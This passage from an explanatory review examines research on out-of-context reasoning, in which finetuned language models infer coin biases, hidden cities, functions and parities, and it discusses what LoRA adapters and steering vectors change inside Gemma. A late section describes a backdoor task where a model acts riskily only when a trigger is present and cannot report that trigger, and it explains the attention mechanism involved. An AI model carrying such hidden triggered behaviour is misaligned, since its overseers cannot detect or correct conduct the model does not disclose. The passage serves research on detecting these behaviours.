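Later work on overconfidence helps only a little in explaining the overshoot. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that supervised finetuning tended to make several open models, including Llama-3.1 and Gemma-9B, relatively overconfident. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), Llama3-8B became overconfident when trained on material it already knew, because its confidence rose faster than its accuracy. On unfamiliar material, confidence and accuracy rose together. The biases of four invented coins are unfamiliar material, so that account would predict little overshoot. In question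 answering, extra confidence in the right answer also lowers the training error, whereas with the coins, extra confidence raises the error.

The conjecture about a hidden step is vague, but ordinary training methods include steps that could have this effect. Many developers cap the size of each update so that a few unusual rows can't change the weights too much. When the model predicts heads at 0.97, a row with tails produces a correction about 32 times as large as a row with heads, in the opposite direction. A cap that shrank the rare large corrections but not the frequent small ones would let the prediction settle above 0.8. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's service did anything like this in these runs.

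Treutlein and colleagues give a learned probability of 0.5 for the fair coins, but their averaging method guarantees this result. They average the probabilities of all outputs whose true probability is 0.5, and for a fair coin this includes both outputs. The average is 0.5 even if a model is nearly certain of "H" in one phrasing and nearly certain of "Yes, tails" in another. So some models may have treated the fair coins as biased in particular phrasings, which would make it harder to tell fair coins from biased ones.

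### Why every model preferred 0.8

When the researchers asked whether 70 or 80 heads in 100 flips was more likely, every model preferred 80, including the models that had trained on 0.7 coins. This looks like a failure to learn the bias, but the overshoot is enough to produce it. If a model predicts heads with a probability of 0.82, then 80 heads should seem to it much more likely than 70:

P(80 heads) / P(70 heads) = [C(100, 80) / C(100, 70)] × (0.82/0.18)¹⁰ ≈ 70

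C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 100 flips are heads. At the true probability of 0.7, the same formula gives odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of 70 heads.

A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would answer "80" in both kinds of run. It would be right in one and wrong in the other, and would average about 0.51 against a baseline of 0.5. The low scores on this question are therefore poor evidence that the models can't report what they have learned.

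The coding question has the same problem. A learned probability of 0.82 is more than 0.1 from 0.7, and 0.97 is more than 0.1 from 0.8, so a model that accurately reported its own predictions would get no credit for the biased coins.

Treutlein and colleagues noticed this problem and rescored the reflection questions, using the learned probabilities as the correct answers. The score on the multiple-choice question did not change. On the coding question, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, and the researchers call the results inconclusive. GPT-4's rise would be expected if the numbers it wrote came at least partly from its own predictions. GPT-3.5's numbers were closer to the true biases than to its predictions, which would be odd if it had derived them from those predictions. It may instead have written the kind of round number that programmers usually give a biased coin.

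Comparing runs is more informative than looking at the average score. Models trained on 0.8 coins preferred "80" more strongly than models trained on 0.7 coins. Using only the strength of this preference, the researchers could identify the kind of coin used to train 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

Luck is a poor explanation for this. If the models' preferences had nothing to do with the coins, even the best-placed dividing line would sort at least 22 of 24 models correctly only about once in 10,000 tries. It would sort 8 of 8 correctly once in 70 tries, so that result is weaker evidence against luck.

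The sorting is evidence against the idea that finetuning merely attached an existing concept of "trick coin" to the name KLS, because that concept would be the same in both kinds of run. It doesn't rule out a concept that comes in degrees. A model that linked KLS more strongly to "biased" might lean further towards the larger number without holding anything like a probability.

Another gap in the design is that both biased coins in each run had the same strength of bias, so the researchers could compare different strengths only across separately finetuned models. Training on more lopsided data might have made a model more likely to choose extreme answers about any coin. A run with one coin at 0.7 and another at 0.8 would have tested this, because the same model would have had to give different answers about the two coins.

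### Could the models have stored a frequency for each prompt?

A table of sixty frequencies, one for each prompt, would fit the training rows perfectly, but it would have no entry for "Is KLS a fair coin?" or for a bet of 25 or 75. GPT-4 answered such questions well, so it must have had some way to derive a different kind of answer from what it had stored.

The model may not have combined the fifteen phrasings into one bias, because it could have relied only on the phrasing in which a program prints "H" or "T". The hundred rows of that phrasing are enough to show that KLS leans towards heads and that a fair coin doesn't. A model could use this one frequency to answer every question about direction and the question about fairness, even if it had learned the other fourteen phrasings as unrelated facts.

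The minimum of 122 flips for telling 0.7 from 0.8 doesn't prove that the models pooled several phrasings, even though each prompt had only a hundred rows. That minimum applies only to independent flips, and the researchers fixed the proportions in each prompt's rows.

Fixed proportions make a partial sample more informative, because the rows that the learner hasn't seen are bound to balance the ones it has. If *n*₀ is the number of independent flips needed and the complete set has *N* rows, the usual correction for sampling without replacement gives

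*n* ≈ *n*₀ / [1 + (*n*₀ − 1)/*N*].

Telling a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin takes about 121 independent flips. It takes about 112 if the flips are drawn at random from the 1,500 rows about one coin, and about 55 if they are drawn at random from the hundred rows of a single prompt. A learner that used only the rows with the simplest phrasing would therefore have more than enough evidence to tell the two coins apart.

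The argument from sample size still partly holds. A model that remembered only five or ten striking rows could not have sorted 22 out of 24, so training must have combined evidence scattered across at least dozens of rows into a result that no single row contains. The more interesting step, in which "success" after one program and "No" after another count towards the same quantity, remains unproven.

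The researchers could test that step by leaving out of the training set every program that prints the side directly, so that a model would have to interpret the code to learn anything about heads. Or they could train KLS on some of the phrasings and test it on the others. *Connecting the Dots* reports neither test for the coins, and its average over fifteen phrasings doesn't show whether the models learned some better than others.

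### Later models

No one appears to have published a replication of the coin task on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the tasks with hidden cities and hidden functions on Google's Gemma 3 12B but left out the coins. It is therefore unknown whether a current model would still overshoot the true biases or would state them better than GPT-4 did, and this can't be inferred from the weak scores of 2024.

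A related experiment suggests that a language model can learn to imitate a biased coin without the overshoot. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce whole strings of flips from a hundred named coins. They describe the strings as calibrated, even though the models could not yet state the biases. They ran the training on their own hardware rather than through a finetuning service whose workings are hidden. Their models could also see the earlier flips in each string, so the two experiments differ in more than the training procedure.

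## Cities, functions and parities: experiments that test shallower explanations

A model could have answered most of the coin questions by learning a single phrasing and linking a coin's name to a loose idea such as "usually heads". The other four tasks in *Connecting the Dots* make this shortcut harder. The hidden item is a city in Locations and an arithmetic rule in Functions. Mixture of Functions removes the name that a model could link to the answer, and Parity Learning hides the values of variables that appear only in sums.

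### What the baseline rules out

Treutlein and colleagues' baseline is how often a model gives the same answer when asked about another hidden item. This screens out famous answers such as Paris. It also rules out a general side effect of finetuning, in which training on thousands of rows of arithmetic might make "x + 14" a more likely answer to any question about a function.

A model can beat this baseline with only rough knowledge. Suppose City 50337 is Paris and a model has learned only that it is in Europe. The other four hidden cities are on other continents, so the model would answer "Paris" far more often for City 50337 than for them. Similarly, a model that had learned only that a function adds a constant could choose between x + 5 and x + 14, the two such functions in the main experiment, and be right half the time, against a baseline of about 1 in 19. A score above the baseline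 therefore means that the model has learned something about that particular item, but how much it has learned depends on which wrong answers it had to reject.

For multiple-choice questions about cities, the researchers compared the finetuned models with untrained ones. When the options were France and its nearest neighbours, even an untrained model could pick out France, because it tended to choose the country in the middle of the group. The researchers therefore used the countries around Belgium as the options when the right answer was France.

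### Hidden cities

The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training set had 25,225 rows, 5,045 for each city, and nearly all gave a distance or compass direction between a hidden city and one of 500 known ones. One row gives the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 km. The hidden city must then lie on a ring around the known one. Two rings usually cross in two places, and a third distance determines which one is the city's location.

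All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. Otherwise a model could have learned that City 50337 is next to Versailles and concluded that it was Paris without using geometry. The researchers also shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km, so that the distances wouldn't match those the model remembered from pretraining.

After training, GPT-3.5 predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. It did worse on cities less than 2,000 km away, although a model that had worked out where the hidden city was should have predicted those distances well too. The researchers think the model had trouble producing distances outside the range it had trained on.

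Asked which city the code stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. Choosing at random among the five hidden cities would give 20%, but a model that had learned only the continent could do much better than that by naming a famous city there. The multiple-choice questions are a stricter test because the continent alone isn't enough to answer them. One version offers Paris alongside Amsterdam, Luxembourg, Berlin and London, and the finetuned models could pick out the right city. They also assigned a 57% probability to the right local dish when the other four options came from neighbouring countries.

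The models mistook Ankara for Istanbul. The two cities are about 350 km apart, roughly the same distance as Paris and London, which the models could tell apart. If a faraway city lies in line with Ankara and Istanbul, a single distance from it rules out Istanbul about seven times in eight, even with noise of up to 200 km either way. A handful of such rows should overcome any reasonable expectation that the answer is Istanbul, so an ideal observer would not have made this mistake.

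The researchers dealt with the problem by using only large, well-known cities. They say the model also has trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The 56% therefore applies to cities that GPT-3.5 was already inclined to name. The training evidence seems to have helped the model choose among familiar cities more than it helped it pinpoint a location, as one would expect if the rows trigger a concept the model already has.

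### Hidden functions

The Functions task uses arithmetic to test less familiar answers. GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions, each with a random six-letter name. A typical row imports a function, applies it to −75 and prints −19. Dividing by 4 and rounding down gives that result, but so does adding 56, so the model has to combine several rows to find the rule.

About half of the 96,000 training rows gave the value of one function at one input between −99 and 98, so each pairing of function and input appeared about 13 times. A model could fit these rows by memorising a table of 198 values for each function, without finding a rule.

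GPT-3.5 nevertheless wrote correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions, which the researchers checked by running the code. It could also supply an input that would produce a given output, although the training rows always put the input first. A memorised table would help little here, because a language model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model avoids this failure with functions by using its existing ability to invert them. Once it has learned that a function subtracts 1, it can add 1 to the output to find the input.

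These functions are so simple that GPT-3.5 must have seen many of them in pretraining. The researchers therefore trained it on a second set of 20 functions, which add or subtract constants of up to about 1,000, with inputs from −1,999 to 1,998. If the number of rows was the same as before, each pairing of function and input appeared 0.6 times on average, so more than half of the pairings never appeared. The models still did well, and could define and invert even x + 883, though this was a less pure test because that function also appeared in rows that combined it with other functions.

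The model can't have just picked x + 883 from a short list of familiar functions. But GPT-3.5 had already learned about addition and the number 883, and could write about "x + 883" if someone typed it. Training may only have linked the function's random name to that combination. The result is therefore compatible with a version of the triggering explanation in which the evidence prompts the model to assemble an answer from familiar parts.

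Familiarity doesn't predict success very well. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign that it could define x + 5, even though neither function had extra training in combinations. For x + 5 it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had apparently learned that the function adds something small. It also did poorly on functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2, despite their extra training.

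The researchers don't know why x + 5 failed. They suggest the cause could be how the model splits text into tokens, the influence of the other functions in the run, or noise. Some random names also caused errors. When a name began with "py", the model sometimes replied with the kind of memory address that Python prints for a function, instead of a definition.

GPT-3.5 was much weaker at combining two functions. Eight of the 19 functions had extra training rows that applied one function to another's output, or added or subtracted their outputs. The researchers then tested the models on the same operations with functions that had appeared only in single-value rows. The models beat the baseline by 6% on composition and 20% on addition and subtraction. This was the only evaluation in the study whose format had appeared in the training data.

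The difference may arise because a model can compute two values in parallel before adding them, whereas in composition it has to finish one before starting the other. This explanation also fits Balesni, Korbak and Evans's finding that their models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps.

### Two functions and no name

A random name such as "City 50337" signals that there is something to learn and gives the model somewhere to attach what it learns. Mixture of Functions has no such name. Each training run used two of five functions: x + 5, 3x, x − 1, x mod 2 and x/2 rounded down. For each row, the researchers drew one of the two functions and showed three inputs with their outputs. Nothing in the text mentioned that there were two functions. The researchers also varied the layout so that the model couldn't rely on labels such as "y =" to store the answer.

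GPT-3.5 reproduced the training distribution almost perfectly. It split its probability for the first output in a row between two numbers, because nothing earlier in the row showed which function was in use.

In the reflection question, the model must pick from a list of all five functions the ones that could have produced the outputs. An answer counts only if it names exactly the right two, so a random pair would be correct one time in ten. GPT-3.5's scores were poor but above the baseline. It also did better than an untrained model at giving the number of functions. That result is less convincing because every run used two functions, so "two" was always correct. A run with three would have shown whether the models had learned the number or only become more likely to answer "two".

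Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that, even without a name for the hidden quantity, the model could still tie what it had learned to the format of the prompt. They began most of their questions with a training prompt whose outputs they had blanked out, because this improved the answers. The experiment is evidence that a model can answer questions about a hidden quantity that has no name, but not that it can do so without a reminder of the training task.

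### Parities

Parity Learning uses eight variables with random five-letter names, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each row shows whether the sum of four, five or six of these variables is odd (1) or even (0). A learner can't simply add up a little evidence from each row, as it can with coin flips.

Suppose a row shows that A + B + C + D is odd. If an observer knows nothing about B, C and D, this result is equally probable whether A is 0 or 1, so it gives them no evidence about A. A learner that counted how often sums containing A were odd would also get almost the same figure for either value of A. Parity is therefore a good test of whether a model does more than link names to answers that often occur with them.

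Some rows are much more revealing because the same variable can appear more than once in a sum. A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1, since the repeated variables cancel. About 18% of five-term rows reduce to a single variable like this. If the three lengths were equally common, that makes about 1,900 of the 32,000 rows, or 240 for each variable. These rows may have helped the models start working out the values, because knowing one variable makes rows about the others easier to use. The models would still have had to work out the cancellation.

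GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking Python to print one variable closely resembles the training task, since it is a sum with one term, but the score was similar when the researchers asked in ordinary English. The models also beat the baseline at using the variables in other code, for example to decide which of two words a program would print. For several of these questions, the researchers first showed the model a few worked examples with unrelated variables. Without them, it tended to answer 0 or 1 whatever the question.

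The researchers repeated this task on two sizes of Llama 3, whose weights are public, using twelve times as many training examples. Both sizes beat the baseline. The 8-billion-parameter model was better at stating the values, while the 70-billion-parameter model was better at using them in text strings and conditional code.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the questions about hidden information in all four tasks where the researchers finetuned both models. They left Functions out of this comparison because of the cost. On the training tasks, GPT-4 was better only in Locations, where its error was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. In Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, as with the coins, GPT-4 predicted new rows no better than GPT-3.5 but answered unfamiliar questions better. It is unclear whether model size explains GPT-4's advantage, because the one comparison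 within a model family gave mixed results.

### Does the model work out the answer when questioned?

A finetuned model might remember its training rows and infer the hidden value from them only when questioned. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put 10, 100 or 200 training examples in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without finetuning it, then asked the same questions without allowing chain of thought. On average, the finetuned models did better in every task.

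| Task | Training rows relevant to a question | GPT-3.5 with up to 200 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | about 5,000 | failed |
| Coins | 1,500 per coin | failed |
| Functions | about 5,000 | above baseline |
| Mixture of Functions | 6,000 | above baseline in most evaluations |
| Parity Learning | 32,000 | failed |

The researchers conclude that the models probably learn the hidden values during finetuning, since a model is unlikely to infer more from rows it remembers than from rows it can see. They also take the failures as a sign that simple pattern matching is unlikely to solve the tasks.

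The unequal numbers of examples are less of a problem than they look, because 200 examples contained ample information for both tasks. Three or four accurate distances are enough to locate a city, and a few more make up for the noise. Twenty random parity rows determine all eight variables about 999 times in 1,000. GPT-3.5 had enough evidence but couldn't use it, and going from 10 to 200 examples brought little or no improvement.

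The choice of model is a more serious weakness. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 learned better from the prompt than GPT-3.5 did on all the tasks. GPT-4o also did better on Locations with the examples in its prompt, though still worse than the finetuned models. The researchers say they chose the tasks to show what finetuning can do and did not try to improve the prompts.

Banning chain of thought also gave finetuning an advantage. Solving a set of parities requires eliminating the variables one after another. A single forward pass can do only a limited number of these steps, whereas finetuning GPT-3.5 on parities involved 500 successive updates to the weights. A model that could write out its working could also take successive steps. The researchers leave that comparison to future work.

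The paper's remark about pattern matching doesn't follow from the model's failures to learn from prompts, because a pattern matcher might also need thousands of updates to find a pattern that it can't pick up from a prompt. The argument about timing is better, but it covers only Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. In the other two tasks, GPT-3.5 could learn from examples in the prompt, and it composed functions better that way than after finetuning. In those tasks, the finetuned model may still be recalling a few pairs of numbers and working out the rule when it answers.

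An experiment that restricts where a model can store what it learns gives more direct evidence about timing. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to existing models and trained only the embeddings of those tokens, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. The training rows stated facts such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, and the questions were about facts that follow from them, such as *a* < *c*.

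An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), gives results for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. When the training facts were barely enough to derive the answers, the results were inconclusive. With additional and contrasting examples, average accuracy was 65% for Llama and 60% for Mistral, against a baseline of 49%. In most cases, this was more accurate than putting the facts in the prompt.

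The models were more accurate when the two items were further apart in the ordering. If they had chained the facts together when questioned, distant pairs would have needed more steps and should have been harder. The result makes sense if training had already arranged the embeddings roughly in order along a line, because distant pairs would then be the easiest to tell apart. Shaki and colleagues conclude that the core of the reasoning happens during training. However, their method allowed training to change only the embeddings, so ordinary finetuning may work differently.

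### Finetuning and prompting on equal terms

More careful comparisons don't show a general advantage for finetuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material through finetuning and in its prompt, except that they put only an eighth of the largest datasets in the prompt. One dataset describes fictional celebrities. After finetuning on sentences that put the name before the description, the model almost never chose the right name when given the description. With the whole dataset in its prompt, it chose correctly nearly every time.

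Prompting was also better than finetuning at reversing comparisons between made-up things and at drawing conclusions from pairs of statements. In a larger network of invented facts about 110 categories, finetuning had some success with reversals, perhaps because other facts in the training set supported the same conclusions. Prompting was still better overall, though neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the training set.

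*Connecting the Dots* tests a different kind of inference, which would explain why its results seem to contradict this one. Lampinen and colleagues state every fact needed for the answer, and the model has to rearrange or combine them. Training it to predict a description from a name doesn't reward it for learning the reverse. In Locations, however, knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps with every row about that city, so training rewards the model for finding the hidden fact. Finetuning would then be better suited to inferring a hidden cause than to reversing stated facts.

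Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by changing the training text. They asked a model to write out what followed from the original documents, added these inferences to the training set, and finetuned on the result. Finetuning this way often worked better than prompting. But they tested only one model, and their made-up words may have interfered with its performance.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to induction, using artificial languages whose strings follow a hidden grammar. They gave 18 open models the same example strings, either by finetuning or in the prompt. A model passed if it assigned new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. They criticise earlier comparisons for using unequal numbers of examples, different model sizes or too little finetuning,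 and by that standard the comparison in *Connecting the Dots* is also unequal.

Finetuning usually worked better than prompting on new strings from the same language. With enough examples, such as 512, every finetuned model separated good strings from bad ones almost perfectly. Prompting results varied much more between models, though a few models came close to their finetuned performance. On languages with some of the grammar's rules changed, finetuning lost its advantage, and both methods worked well only for the language closest to the original. None of these tests required a model to state the grammar or use it for an unrelated task, so they don't show which method would do better on a reflection question.

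Ghosh and colleagues also found that learning from the prompt depended heavily on which tokens made up the strings, even when the grammar was the same. It was worst with tokens that were rare in the model's pretraining data. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that prompting worked less well when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. GPT-3.5's failures in 2024 may therefore have been partly due to names like "City 50337" and random six-letter strings, and not only to difficulty combining the evidence.

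*Learning without training* (2025) compares two ways of teaching a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, by putting input–output pairs in its context or by finetuning it on the same pairs. The error on new inputs fell in much the same way in both cases. A large gap between finetuning and prompting is therefore not inevitable, and probably depends on the task and on how the model was trained beforehand.

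Whether a model can infer the hidden property also depends on how it is finetuned. When Wang and colleagues repeated Locations and Functions on Gemma 3 12B, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The model showed almost no ability to answer questions about the hidden city or function when they added weights to every layer, but it did much better when they added them to one well-chosen layer, probably because it was less able to overfit the training rows.

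## What training changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues found that Gemma gave better answers about the hidden city when they trained fewer of its weights. In an online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed that finetuning does little more than attach a new name to a concept the model already has. The Gemma result fits this proposal better than the idea that finetuning works mainly by storing as much of the evidence as possible.

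### A new name for an old concept

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Suppose a meaningless name stands for the function x − 176. Before finetuning, the model can already discuss "x − 176" if someone types it, so some pattern in its activations must represent that function. The new name activates this pattern only weakly, as it does every other pattern. On Byrnes's account, each training step slightly strengthens the link from the name to x − 176, because this makes the outputs in the training data more probable. After tens of thousands of steps, the name activates the pattern strongly.

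Finetuning builds only the connection from the function's name to the internal state that represents x − 176, and everything else was already in place. The earliest layers recognise the name, slightly later layers produce the state, and the remaining layers produce output that suits it. The model can write out the function's definition because pretraining on code and mathematics homework taught it how. It need not have seen x − 176 before, since language models can represent new combinations of familiar concepts, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate. Byrnes therefore finds the results unsurprising, and he doubts that "reasoning" is the right word for them unless producing any token counts as reasoning.

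He extends the account to Mixture of Functions, where the hidden quantity has no name. In this task, the prompt's layout could activate the concept, or training might make every input activate it.

In *All of Owain_Evans's Comments + Replies*, Evans accepts that the explanation makes sense. But he points out that the models predicted the training rows much more reliably than they stated the hidden information, so learning to predict the rows doesn't automatically teach a model to state the information. Johannes Treutlein then compared each model's accuracy on inputs outside the training range with its accuracy at writing definitions, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. One model predicted 1.75x accurately for inputs within the training range, yet its definitions included x × 2, x × 3.5 and x × 15.72. If the function's name had just triggered the concept "1.75x", the model should have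 been able to write it down. It probably made some of its predictions in another way.

The results are also easier to call unsurprising in hindsight. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans says that most of the results surprised him, and that most of the alignment researchers he informally asked beforehand expected the experiments to fail. Byrnes's account also doesn't predict which concepts a model will learn. GPT-3.5 could presumably represent x + 5 as easily as x − 1, but it learned to define only x − 1.

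Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion, shared Byrnes's interpretation but drew a more worrying conclusion. Once training has built one implicit concept, later training steps can build it into another. Repeating this could produce many layers of concepts that appear nowhere in the training text and that nobody knows how to find or remove. The 2024 experiments offer little evidence either way. GPT-3.5 barely beat the baseline at composing two newly learned functions, which suggests that new concepts don't combine easily when the model answers, but Ruthenis meant combinations formed during training.

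### What LoRA can add to a layer

Testing Byrnes's account requires looking at the weights, which OpenAI doesn't publish for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Gemma's weights are public, and LoRA stores the changes from fine-tuning separately from the original network, which makes them easier to inspect.

Part of each layer multiplies the activations *h* by a large matrix of weights *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, which training adjusts. The layer's output then changes by

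Δ(*h*) = (α/*r*) *BAh* = (α/*r*) Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ · *h*).

Here α is a fixed scaling factor, the rank *r* is the number of terms in the sum, *a*ᵢ is a row of *A*, and *b*ᵢ is a column of *B*. The product *a*ᵢ · *h* measures how well the current activations match *a*ᵢ and determines how much of *b*ᵢ the layer adds.

A steering vector is simpler than LoRA because researchers add the same list of numbers *v* to the activations every time, turning *h* into *h* + *v* whatever the value of *h*. LoRA also adds to the activations, so *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes it as a set of conditional steering vectors, in which the rows of *A* detect conditions and the columns of *B* give the directions in which to steer. LoRA with a rank of 64 could in principle detect many kinds of input and respond differently to each. If it adds nearly the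 same thing for every input, it does no more than a single steering vector could.

### How Gemma's adapters behaved

Wang and colleagues applied LoRA with a rank of 64 only to the MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. In one version they trained these additions in every layer, and in the other they trained a single matrix in a single layer. Besides Locations and Functions, they used two tasks in which a model learns to choose risky or safe options and then has to describe its own tendency. In one, the Risk Backdoor task, the model chooses risky options only when a trigger appears in the prompt.

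When LoRA was applied to a single layer, the best layer depended on the task. For risky and safe choices, LoRA on one layer at around layers 20 to 30 did about as well as LoRA on every layer. For the function 3x + 2, a single layer worked anywhere in the early and middle layers. For Tokyo, only layers 14 to 16 gave results clearly better than failure.

| Task | Best layer | Where the directly trained vector goes | Answers about the hidden information |
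|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | 22 | last token before the answer | vector at least as good as LoRA |
| Function 3x + 2 | 2 | the function's name | vector at least as good as LoRA |
| Location of Tokyo | 15 | the city's code name | vector at least as good as LoRA |
| Risky only after a trigger | none worked | last token before the answer | vector and LoRA both failed |

The function's early position in the network fits Byrnes's account well. A change in layer 2 comes before nearly all of the network's computation, so the later layers can process the name as if it were an arithmetic expression.

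If LoRA on every layer failed on functions and cities because of overfitting, the extra weights let the model predict the training rows without connecting the name to the right concept, and training did not favor making that connection. A model's failure to name the city after finetuning on every layer would then not show that it lacked the concept.

To see what a single-layer LoRA had learned, the researchers recorded the vector it added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of a passage unrelated to any of the tasks, about Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. They then measured the cosine similarity of every pair among the 40 vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Nearly all of the 780 pairs had an absolute value close to 1. If the additions had been spread evenly over the 64 available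 directions, the typical absolute value would have been about 0.1.

These figures don't rule out conditional behaviour. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, and taking the absolute value also removes the sign. A LoRA layer that added a large vector along the line at one token and a small or even reversed one at another would get the same scores as a layer that added a constant vector.

So the researchers also fixed the amount added. They took the average direction of the additions, or their first principal component, which is the line along which the additions vary most. They scaled it to LoRA's average strength and added the result to the original model in place of LoRA. On the function 3x + 2, these vectors could match LoRA in early layers, but overall they gave more variable results and generalised less well. Adding a constant vector therefore accounts for much of what LoRA did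 there, and the variation from token to token accounts for some of the rest.

The other method trained a single vector instead of using LoRA. The researchers froze the whole network, started from a random vector of length 1 and adjusted it so that the model predicted the training rows better. For functions and cities, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. Shaki and colleagues similarly trained only the embeddings of new tokens. As the table shows, the researchers' vectors did at least as well as LoRA on every task except the one with the trigger.

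This is strong evidence that the model has not memorised a table of inputs and outputs. The network receives the same vector whether the function's input is 3 or 90, so its frozen weights must compute the different outputs. The network could already multiply by 3 and add 2, and training supplied a few thousand numbers that make it do so whenever a particular name appears.

Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents the hidden concept and uses that representation for many purposes, and that training steers the activations towards it. They call this a fuzzy hypothesis. For functions and cities, it is close to Byrnes's account. It also supports the triggering explanation, although the evidence still had to select 3x + 2 from an enormous number of other functions, and no single training row did that.

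Later studies have found similar effects. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) builds vectors in both of these ways to recover behaviour that LoRA had taught. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train steering vectors to improve models' step-by-step reasoning. The vectors achieved a large part of the improvement from full finetuning.

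But a vector can improve a model's answers without representing a deep concept. The one that Sinii and colleagues added in the last layer worked mainly by making the answer more likely to start with words such as "To" and "Step". A similar effect is less likely to explain the vectors in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, because their training examples contained distances or numbers and the questions called for quite different answers.

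### Several vectors for the same city

If training finds the model's own representation of Tokyo, one would expect the vector to contain something recognisable. The logit lens can check this by multiplying the vector by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token probabilities. For the model trained to choose safely, the tokens that the extracted vector raised most included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese word for "reduce", although "clarinet" was also in the top ten. For Tokyo, the list included "teger", "URI" and "engender", with nothing about Japan. The vector may still be connected with Tokyo, because the logit lens skips the layers between the vector and the output, and those layers may turn it into something recognisable.

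A more direct test compares the trained vectors with an obvious steering vector for making "City 12345" behave like London. To compute the obvious vector, researchers average the activations for "London" over many sentences and subtract the activations for the code name. Adding this vector to the code name's activations in an early layer also gives good answers. Yet the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it, and fairly low similarity with each other when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

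This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training finds a single representation of a concept. One possible explanation is that later layers respond to only a small part of each vector. If two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along the direction those layers respond to and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, even though they have the same effect. The random starting vector may also contribute. Training doesn't correct any part of it that doesn't affect the training error, so that part may remain at the end.

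Research on how models refuse harmful requests supports this explanation. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that vectors made by different methods worked through interchangeable circuits when added at the same layer, shared some of their important dimensions, and kept most of their effect when 85–96% of their entries were removed. It is unknown whether this also holds for cities and functions. Until someone checks, Wang's experiments are better evidence that the frozen network can produce the right behaviour than that training finds one particular representation of it.

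### A constant vector and a trigger

In the Risk Backdoor task, the model should choose riskily when a trigger appears in the prompt and safely otherwise. With a trained constant vector, the model got almost every new example of the training task right, even though a vector that is the same with or without the trigger shouldn't be able to produce this behavior.

Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The network compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies information, called values, from tokens whose keys match. A steering vector added at the last token could change that token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. If the trigger's values happened to favour risky choices, the model would make them only when the trigger was present. To test this, the researchers left the steering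 vector in place but replaced the last token's queries with those of the original model. When they did this in every layer, the trigger stopped working, which they call preliminary evidence for their explanation.

However, the model couldn't report that it had a trigger. On questions about the trigger, LoRA and the steering vector both did worse than the original model. This result is the clearest support for Evans's reply, because the model had learned the behaviour almost perfectly but still gave no useful answers about it. Since LoRA failed too, the result doesn't show that a steering vector is too simple for the task.

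### How coin flips could add up

The coin task, which Wang and colleagues left out, would test their hypothesis differently. "Tokyo" and "3x + 2" are separate concepts, and training has to pick the right one. To predict a coin well, training also has to set a quantity, the probability of heads.

A simplified calculation shows how single flips could do both. Suppose the model is frozen and training adjusts only a vector *v* added at the name KLS. Each phrasing *j* has two possible outputs, and the model's log-odds for the first of them are *u*ⱼ · *v*, where

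*u*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ*c* + *n*ⱼ.

The vector *c* is an existing direction for "lands heads" that every phrasing shares. The number *s*ⱼ is +1 if the first output means heads and −1 if it means tails. The vector *n*ⱼ is specific to one phrasing. All the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

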